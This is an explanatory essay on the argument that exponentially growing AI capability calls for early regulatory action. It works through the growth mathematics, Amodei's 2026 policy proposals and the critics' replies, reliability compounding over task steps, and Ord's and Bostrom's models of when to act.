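# Exponential AI Progress and the Case for Acting Early

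## What the argument says

Many people who work on the risks of AI argue that because AI capability, or the computing power behind it, grows exponentially, governments and companies must act before anyone can see the danger. Heads of AI companies make this argument, as do campaigners who want those companies to stop. Critics reply that early rules tend to miss their target, that the growth may slow down, or that it is already too fast for any law to keep up with.

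A riddle about a pond illustrates most of the reasoning. A water lily doubles in area every day, and on day 30 it will cover the pond and kill everything else in the water. On which day does it cover half the pond? The answer is day 29, so an owner who waits until then to act has one day left to save the pond.

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same proportion in each equal period. That proportion per unit of time is the growth rate, r, and the quantity's doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by r. The lily's doubling time is one day. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings that earn 2% a year take 35 years to double. The level is the area the leaves cover on a given day, and full cover is a threshold, a level at which something important changes.

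The riddle leaves out the response time, which is the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect. Suppose the owner has to order a machine that takes five days to arrive. The last useful day to decide is then day 25, when the lily covers about 3% of the pond. If the machine takes ten days, the last useful day is day 20, when the lily covers 0.1%. In general, if the response time is L and the doubling time is T, the quantity doubles L/T times during the response, so the decision has to be made by the time the quantity reaches 2^(−L/T) of the threshold.

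A plant that spreads at a constant rate, covering another thirtieth of the pond each day, also fills the pond on day 30. An owner with a five-day wait still has to decide by day 25, but by then the plant covers 83% of the water and the need to act is obvious. The deadline is the same when the plant grows exponentially, but the pond still looks nearly empty when that deadline arrives.

### The premises

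Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Some quantity that matters for the danger grows exponentially.
2. Serious harm, or the loss of human control over AI systems, lies beyond some threshold of that quantity.
3. Responses take time, and that time does not shrink as the growth continues.
4. Some options disappear on the way to the threshold.

Therefore people have to start acting while the level still looks harmless. This is early intervention, which means acting to prevent harm before anyone can observe it.

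The growth premise requires that the quantity growing exponentially be the same one the threshold applies to. If computing power doubles every year and each doubling adds one fixed step of ability, then computing power grows exponentially but ability grows in a straight line. The campaign group PauseAI gives little attention to this difference in *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, whose figures date from 2024. The group lists improvements in chips, data and algorithms and concludes that they compound into exponential growth in capabilities. The arithmetic about inputs is sound. When factors multiply, their growth rates add, so ten times the chips and ten times the efficiency give a hundred times the effective computing power. Researchers still have to measure how much a hundredfold increase in computing power increases ability or danger.

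Nobody knows where the AI threshold is, but under exponential growth this matters less than one might expect. If the fish die when the lily covers half the pond rather than all of it, the owner's deadline moves by one day. If the estimate is off by a factor of a thousand, the deadline moves by about ten days. A bigger problem for the argument is that there may be no threshold on the chosen measure, because harm builds up gradually or depends mostly on who is using the systems.

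Without the premise that options disappear, a late response would be expensive but could still repair the damage. The owner could clear the pond on day 31 and restock it. Some steps in AI cannot be undone. For example, developers cannot recall an "open-weight" model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download, after they release it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point this out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts.

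People often add that small changes made now will have large effects later because they compound. The premises above do not imply this, since they concern when to decide, not how much a given act is worth. An act's effects compound only if it alters something that multiplies. Pulling up part of the lily on day 3 also removes everything that part would have grown into, whereas a fence the owner builds on day 3 does not grow. A safety rule could resemble either. PauseAI describes AI progress as compounding but does not argue there that safety measures compound too.

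### Amodei's essay of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Anthropic's page of the same title, which presents the accompanying proposals, similarly describes policymaking as "built for a slower world".

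The essay contains all the premises, though it supports some more strongly than others. For growth, Amodei cites scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power used on it. He adds that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the laws hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". For response time, he notes that Congress can take several years to act. He is less exact about thresholds. He thinks that models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, that biological risks may come soon and that dangerous autonomous behaviour may follow. He gives the least attention to closing options, but he worries that AI could lock an economy into extreme inequality in a way that is "very hard to unstick" and make some forms of repression permanent.

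He also worries that the first policy steps are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He gives no measurement to support that figure, which is best read as an insider's impression.

Amodei concedes that AI laws written in 2023 and 2024 would have stood a high chance of imposing pointless duties while missing the real dangers. At the time, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He had seen a similar problem with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, ones that turned out to matter very little could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy. So in 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require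 developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

Now, he argues, "the risks are clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He wants mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block a model that fails, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

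This makes the essay a less pure example of the argument than its title suggests. Amodei is asking governments to act on cybersecurity after the danger became visible, and the "window of opportunity" in his closing pages is open largely because the evidence and a public backlash have arrived. He does ask for early intervention on biological and autonomy risks. He also writes that AI may before long look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, and may then need tougher rules, but "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He would lay foundations for those rules and wait. A reader who accepts the Treebeard comparison may wonder why it does not apply there as well.

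### Reactions to the essay

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of locking in its own dominance or using fear as marketing.

Amodei has money at stake. Anthropic filed a draft for its stock listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The November share sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of it, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). It is less clear which way this pushes him, because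 investors like to hear that a product is immensely powerful but presumably dislike a regulator with the power to block it.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argued that Anthropic's proposed rules would entrench established companies, because only wealthy ones could pay for independent testing and a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork. But according to The Decoder, the rules would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so Miller's start-up would be exempt. His argument is stronger about the future. Anthropic proposes to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, since dangerous models will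 probably need less computing power over time. Such criteria could one day cover smaller firms.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead on AI, also calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules to shut out its rivals. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Sacks's warning that a licensing agency would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn sides with Amodei on regulation, observing that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, although large chains probably find compliance easier. The comparison weakens the claim that regulation kills competition, but it is less relevant to the queues,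 since a restaurant does not need a fresh inspection for every new dish.

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Some campaigners objected that his rules govern the release of very powerful AI models, when they see developing them as the danger. They also argued that a coalition of democracies racing for the lead would still have reason to cut corners on safety. Amodei has since moved somewhat closer to their position, calling for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) but still rejecting a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

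Amodei's interests don't affect whether the premises are true, but they are a reason to give less weight to claims that rest on his word, such as the year's lag, and to look for outside evidence on the rest.

### Three objections

**The curve may bend.** Growth often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling. In the standard version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is only a tenth lower, which an observer could easily miss. Whether the bend helps depends on where the ceiling is. A lily that can never cover more than half the pond won't fill it, but one with a ceiling of twice the pond's area will, about a day later than if its growth had stayed exponential. The curve can also bend upwards, if AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Bengio and colleagues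 think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030.

**Early action may be misdirected.** Amodei, who is on the other side of the debate, gives an example in his account of 2023 and 2024. He has said much the same about slowing AI development in 2023, which he thinks "made little sense" because nobody had a clear use for the extra time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects, and by the time they know, it is hard to steer. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", in a passage that the critic Evgeny Morozov chose for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

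The dilemma is not in itself an argument for or against early rules. Collingridge favoured small steps and decisions that are easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling revisit this incremental approach in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, applying it to present-day debates about responsible innovation. The approach suits a slow technology better than a fast one, because each round of trial and error takes time.

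Bengio and colleagues call the AI version the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In the pond example, an owner who first wants proof that lilies kill fish has to add the time that study takes to the five days for the machine. If the study takes another five days, it has to begin when the lily covers 0.1% of the water.

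**There may be too little time to respond.** Slow responses are a reason to start early, but if they are slow enough, it is already too late to start. Amodei's own estimates come close to supporting this objection. He puts powerful AI perhaps one or two years away and says that Congress can take several years to act, so a law passed at the usual speed would arrive too late. He hopes legislators will move much faster than that. By September he was also urging companies to set standards together in the meantime, because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). The objection is a reason to prefer quicker instruments, or ones that governments prepare in advance, but not a reason to wait.

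### What is mathematical and what needs evidence

The conclusion follows mathematically from the premises. If a quantity has a constant doubling time T and a response takes a fixed time L, the last useful decision comes when the quantity reaches 2^(−L/T) of a fixed threshold. No discovery about AI could change that. The premises, however, are all empirical. Researchers would have to measure whether anything in AI grows at a constant rate and whether danger increases with it. Records show how long laws and company safeguards take. Which options close, and when, has to be settled case by case.

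The phrase "looks harmless" also contains an unstated premise, because a lily that covers 3% of a pond looks harmless only to someone who misjudges how it grows. Experiments can test whether people misjudge such growth, and some use the pond problem itself. The claim about small changes is partly mathematical. Whether a change affects the level or the growth rate is a factual question, but once that is known, the size of the later effect can be calculated.

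## What a small change is worth on an exponential curve

Call today's level x0, the growth rate r and the threshold X. If growth is exponential, the level after a time t is

x(t) = x0·e^(rt)

Setting x(t) equal to X and taking logarithms gives the time left until the threshold:

T = ln(X/x0)/r

T is the time remaining until the level reaches the threshold, and d is the doubling time. If the level has to double n more times to reach the threshold, T = n·d. To work out what a change is worth, we alter x0 or r and calculate how much later the level reaches the threshold.

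The examples below use a doubling time of 4.3 months, which means growth of about sevenfold in a year. The research organisation METR (2026) measured about the same doubling time, 131 days, for the length of software task that leading AI models can complete.

### A cut in the level

Suppose something destroys 10% of the quantity overnight and the rest keeps growing at the old rate. Replacing x0 with 0.9·x0 lengthens T by ln(1/0.9)/r, which is 0.15 of a doubling time, or about 20 days. Halving the quantity adds one doubling time, 4.3 months, and destroying 90% of it adds a little over 14 months.

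The delay depends only on the size of the cut and the growth rate r. A 10% cut delays the threshold by 20 days, whether it happens five years or five weeks beforehand.

The early cut does less than many people would expect, although its effect does compound in absolute terms. Taking 10 units away from 100 makes the quantity about 10,000 units smaller after ten more doublings. But it would otherwise have been 102,400 units, so it is still 10% lower and still 20 days behind.

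The result changes a little if each day's harm is proportional to the level, instead of harm starting at a threshold. A 10% cut made n doublings before a fixed date then prevents 10% × (1 − 2^(−n)) of the total harm up to that date. This is 5% with one doubling to go, 9.7% with five and 9.99% with ten. Cutting earlier prevents more harm, but the gain from acting before the last few doublings is almost nothing, because most of the harm happens near the end.

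### A cut in the growth rate

If a policy permanently lowers the growth rate r by 10%, the remaining time T becomes T/0.9, which is 11% longer. This adds 2.4 months if five doublings remain, and half a month if one remains. A permanent 10% cut in the growth rate adds more time than a one-off 10% cut in the level if more than about 1.4 doublings remain.

A lasting cut in the growth rate is worth more the earlier it starts, but this is also true of linear growth. The plant that spreads over another thirtieth of the pond each day would also take 11% longer to fill the remaining water if it spread 10% more slowly.

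Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in computing power would affect the time horizon of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that the pace at which algorithms improve depends on the computing power available for experiments. Since computing power and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, their model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

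OpenAI's own spending forecasts imply that its computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. In a projection based on those forecasts, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives about seven years later than under the old trend. The delay is longer for the 80% milestone because more of the growth needed to reach it falls in the slower period.

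The evidence for the model is fairly thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off at the top. They do not call this result decisive. Their model also assumes that AI researchers cannot speed up progress without more computing power.

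Small differences in growth rate also matter when two quantities have to keep pace with each other. Suppose AI capability doubles every year while the capacity to test and control it grows 1.9 times a year. After ten years, capability has grown 1,024-fold and control capacity 613-fold, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 1.67. After twenty years, it has grown by a factor of 2.8. The ratio grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between the two continuous growth rates. Someone who wants safeguards to keep up therefore has good reason to close the gap in growth rates early.

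### A pause

A three-month pause delays reaching the threshold by three months, whether the pause happens this year or in five years. Running at half speed for six months has the same effect. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the pause is equivalent to a one-off 38% cut in level, since 2^(−3/4.3) is 0.62.

Developers may catch up after a pause, for example because chips and research ideas accumulated during it. If they recover a third of the lost growth, a three-month pause amounts to a two-month delay. How much they would recover, and at what stage a pause does the most good, are strategic questions that can't be settled with the growth formula.

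### Removing a fixed amount

Suppose the number of lily leaves in a pond doubles every day and reaches 200,000 on day 30, when the pond is full. The owner has time to pull up 100 leaves. On day 20 the pond contains 195, so this removes about half of them and delays the pond filling up by about a day. On day 29 it contains 100,000, and the same work delays it by about two minutes.

Because the plant grows exponentially, pulling up 100 leaves early gains more time than pulling up 100 later. If it spread by a constant number of leaves per day, pulling up 100 would gain the same amount of time on any date.

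The table compares the delays in days, assuming a doubling time of 131 days. The fixed amount is 0.05% of the threshold, the same share as the 100 leaves.

| Doublings left | 10% off the level | 10% off the growth rate, permanently | 30-day pause | Fixed amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 146 | 30 | 136 |
| 5 | 20 | 73 | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 0.2 |

Which column fits an AI policy depends on how the policy works. Confiscating 10,000 chips resembles pulling up leaves in that it would halve a cluster of 20,000 and barely affect a cluster of a million. But unlike leaves, chips don't multiply on their own. If a company's growth comes from investors' money, it can order replacements, and the confiscation then works more like a short pause. General rules tend to act on proportions. A rule that makes every developer spend 5% of its computing power on safety tests takes more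 from a large developer than from a small one, and its effect on timing doesn't depend on how large the industry has become.

### Growth during the response

During a response, the level grows by a factor of 2^(L/d), where L is the response time and d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, that is a factor of 7 in one year, 48 in two and about 330 in three. Small errors in the doubling time change these factors a lot. METR's range for its estimate is 107 to 161 days, which gives a factor between 23 and 113 over a two-year response.

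This affects the content of a measure as well as its deadline. If lawmakers design a testing regime around today's systems and it takes effect in two years, it will have to work for systems at a level 48 times higher.

The owner's spare time is T − L, so cutting the response time by a month adds as much spare time as delaying the growth by a month. Suppose officials could save three months by drafting a measure in advance. To gain the same three months by acting on the growth, someone would have to destroy 38% of the quantity or stop its growth for three months. The draft saves the same amount of time whenever officials write it, as long as it is ready when needed and still fits the problem.

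### When the growth rate itself changes

For many kinds of growth, a quantity that is cut by a small fraction c while growing at a rate g takes about c/g to grow back, so it reaches the threshold later by about that amount. If g is constant, the date of the cut makes no difference. If g is falling, as on the upper part of an S-curve, a late cut causes a longer delay than an early one. On a standard S-curve that began with a 4.3-month doubling time, a 10% cut at half the ceiling causes a delay of 38 days, compared with 20 days for the same cut near the start.

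If g is rising, early cuts have the advantage. The textbook example is

dx/dt = k·x²

Here doubling the level quadruples the speed of growth. Dividing by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = k·t, so the level goes to infinity at

T = 1/(k·x0)

Cutting the current level by 10% makes the time left, T, 11% longer. That adds more than six months when five years are left, and 20 days when six months are left. Cutting the growth rate, k, by 10% has the same effect.

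Growth of this kind, called hyperbolic, would also be easy to misread. If two years remain, the first doubling takes twelve months, the next takes six and the one after that takes three. After the first doubling, the level would pass every finite threshold within a year, but an observer who assumed exponential growth would expect only one more doubling in that time. A decision that allows for a response time L has to come before the level reaches 1/(k·L), and this limit hardly depends on where a distant threshold lies.

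Nothing real becomes infinite, so at some point the equation must stop describing the world. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how AI systems that help build their successors could produce such growth, and finds it harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He starts with equations in which the level x grows at a speed proportional to x^a. Growth is exponential if a is 1, and if a is any higher, the level reaches infinity in a finite time. Early cuts may still help only a little. If a is 1.1, a 10% cut in the level lengthens the time to infinity by only 1.1%.

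Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if the speed is proportional to x·ln x, the growth rate keeps rising, but slowly. He calls the time it takes to go from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. The level can only shoot to infinity if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, and he expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers cannot shorten it any more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth well before it gets near infinity and bend it into an S-curve. After that bend, late cuts have the advantage over early ones.

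In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate whether AI progress feeds back on itself strongly enough to accelerate. They ask how much a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of further improvement, including through the help that better AI gives to research. If the speed rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates without any extra people or chips. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, which they call a knife-edge, and if it rises by less, growth slows down.

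In their calibration, acceleration requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been growing. Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration after it starts. For example, AI may speed up only the parts of research where results are easy to check. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates fall both above and below the threshold for acceleration, and they rely on poor measures of research inputs and outputs.

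On present evidence, self-accelerating AI progress is a reason to think early cuts might be worth more than late ones, but it would be a mistake to count on that.

### Small gains in reliability

People who say that small increments matter in AI are often making a different point, that small gains in accuracy compound over the steps of a task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps it has a 50% chance of finishing, from 69 to 138.

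Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. A model completes a task of length H with probability s when

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

When p is close to 1 and s is 50%, H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles H. A small increase in p is therefore worth more late, when p is already high, than early. Raising p from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step to H, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps.

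Under the same formula, rapid progress can look like stagnation. For the length to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would think progress was stalling.

The same arithmetic applies to safety. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of doing something irreversible, the chance that it does so within 1,000 steps is 63%. A safeguard that halves the risk per step brings this down to 39%.

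Sinha and colleagues tested how well models keep going on a long but easy task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond what the model was given.

In the first experiment, the models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although most were equally good at a single step.

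The models started out nearly perfect and got worse over successive turns, so their error rate was not constant, though a constant rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same drop by turn 15. The researchers suspected that a model's own mistakes were leading it to make more. To test this, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its record, the less accurate it was at turn 100, even for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. With no errors in the record, those very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100.

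When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got past six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, the longest list was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. Applying the formula anyway gives an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points produced a fivefold difference in length.

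Adding up numbers is much simpler than running a company or carrying out a cyberattack, and Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also count a run as a failure after one mistake, whereas in practice an agent can often notice an error and fix it.

The assumption of independent steps looks doubtful for more realistic work. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied it to METR's software tasks by proposing that each agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person. If so, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. The measured figure for the best AI model then available was a quarter, which is close given the noise in the data.

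But Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task, and found that the rate fell for every model. It fell faster for humans, who rarely fail once they are past the beginning of a task. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction and withdrew his hypothesis. Hamilton warns that the data are limited, and METR's original curve, which has a different shape, fits them about as well.

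METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives another sign that failures are not independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that much of the failure comes from particular tasks the model cannot do, rather than from bad luck at some step. Making each step slightly more reliable would do little to help with those tasks.

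The shape of the curve affects how much a small gain is worth. With a constant failure rate, halving the rate doubles the time horizon. Forethought's paper wrongly states that this would hold for any curve. If the failure rate falls as Hamilton's formula describes, with the typical value Ord reports for AI agents, halving it at every point makes the time horizon about 3.2 times as long.

The shape matters even more for predicting when AI will cross a threshold. Suppose a danger requires an AI that completes a certain task 99% of the time rather than 50%. With a constant failure rate, the 99% time horizon is a seventieth of the 50% one, so AI would need about six more doublings to go from 50% to 99% on that task. At 4.3 months per doubling, that takes 26 months. With Hamilton's formula, it would need about ten doublings, which would take nearly four years. Ord leans slightly towards Hamilton's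 curve, but considers estimates at 99% deeply uncertain.

### When earlier is better

An exponential curve grows at the same percentage rate at every point, so a measure that works in percentages is as effective after a doubling as before it. Exponential growth alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a 10% cut, or a three-month pause, today over the same measure next year.

The slogan that small changes now have large effects later is true of lasting changes to a growth rate and of tools that remove a fixed amount. It would also be true of one-off cuts if AI progress began to feed on itself. Anyone who relies on the slogan has to show that their measure is one of the first two kinds or that AI progress will feed on itself. They also need a separate argument if they claim that a measure will be harder or impossible later, perhaps because the industry will have become too powerful to regulate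 or because developers will have already released the dangerous model.

The response time is still a good reason to decide early, but it only sets a deadline. If a law only lowers the level by a fixed percentage, passing it two years before the deadline would cause no more delay than passing it just in time.

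## Models of when to act

The delay formulas give an extra month the same value whenever it comes, and they leave out what people give up to get it. Models of timing include those losses. They also account for learning, since people usually understand a danger better as it gets closer.

### Which work to do early

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asks when an hour of work against a threat to humanity's survival does the most good. He finds one reason to work late and several to work early.

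The reason to work late is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then learn that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Amodei describes the same mistake when he complains about the AI laws of 2023 and 2024.

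Course setting is worth more when it is done early. If a movement is training specialists for one particular danger when it needs generalists, it wastes fewer years of training if someone notices the mistake sooner. Self-improvement, by which Ord means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, is also worth more early. A student who takes a degree at 20 has longer to use it than one who takes it at 50.

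The case for acting early can be even stronger for building a movement, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thinks an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. This growth stops when the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and recruiting too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that each stage can't start until the one before is finished, like the floors of a skyscraper. Extra workers therefore can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure of this factor, because the business examples he knows of suggest starting only a couple of years ahead.

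He concludes that people should recruit, train and set priorities first and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He makes an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is real or draws in other researchers. He guesses, without data, that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

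The size of both effects depends on how much time is left. Ord assumed 25 to 35 years because a survey of experts at the time gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. If a field grows by 20% a year, an hour spent growing it becomes about 100 hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 after five. Nearsightedness also matters less over five years. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon would therefore need to adjust the 2014 schedule.

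### Launching now or waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities, given that it might kill everyone, a risk he did much to draw attention to. Here he counts only the interests of people who are already alive. They will all die eventually if nobody builds superintelligence, so he compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

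He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people alive today have another 40 years on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

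(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%.

The result depends on assuming an enormous gain in lifespan and on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. If it added the full amount but people discounted future years at Bostrom's medium rate of 3% a year, the cut-off would be 44%.

In his next model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but about 2.5% of them die annually of other causes. Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a hundredth of it per year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so waiting loses 1.25 points and it is better to launch at once. If research removes a tenth of the risk per year, waiting gains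 five points for the same loss, and it remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%.

Bostrom's formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50%:

| Fall in risk per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the delay. When it is very fast, researchers soon remove most of the risk, and further delay gains little. If the starting risk is only 5%, immediate launch is best unless research removes more than a third of the risk every year.

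These answers depend heavily on the deaths that occur during the wait. Bostrom notes that if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90% without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would harm people less than a 10-year wait does now.

A simpler model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, looks at the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans. Let h be the yearly rate at which other catastrophes could wipe out humanity, and p(t) the risk from launching at time t. The chance of a good outcome is

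e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − p(t), rises by a larger proportion each year than h. Suppose h is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 50%, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is then after 38 years, when the risk has fallen to about 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of research progress, Bostrom's model gives a launch after nine years, at a risk of 19%. A planner who counts individual lifespans launches sooner because a person's annual risk of death is much higher than humanity's annual risk of extinction.

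Binder's formula also shows why the people in charge might launch sooner than is good for everyone else. A government that put its own risk of destruction at 1% a year, and cared only about its own survival, would launch at a risk of 9%.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, although much of Bostrom's earlier work was about them, and measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. Many people care about what happens after their own deaths. Häggström expects that most would be appalled by an offer of a very long life in exchange for even a small chance of everyone dying in 2030, though he has no survey to support this. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In his view, developers should get the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble.

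Bostrom writes that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that he put off a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which "might never get done". He has told critics that he does not regard counting only existing people as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible moral view. He added that governments also give little weight to people in the far future. He said that the 97% figure marks only the point at which life expectancy would fall, not an acceptable level of risk.

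Häggström finds the disclaimer about existing people inadequate because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for speed while denying that he recommends speed. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. The gap between nine and 38 years supports Häggström's view that the choice of whom to count matters a great deal. But the deaths of existing people still matter. About 170,000 people die every day, and anyone who favours a long delay has to explain why its benefits outweigh the lives that earlier success might save.

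### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He divides the time before launch into two periods: the years before anyone has a system capable enough to deploy, and any deliberate pause after that. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the capable system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He therefore assumes that safety progress in the second period is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about a year, roughly the same as in the first period for several years, and very slow after that.

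Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years once the system exists. If planners can also control how quickly they reach that point, getting there faster is often best, because safety research is most productive afterwards. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

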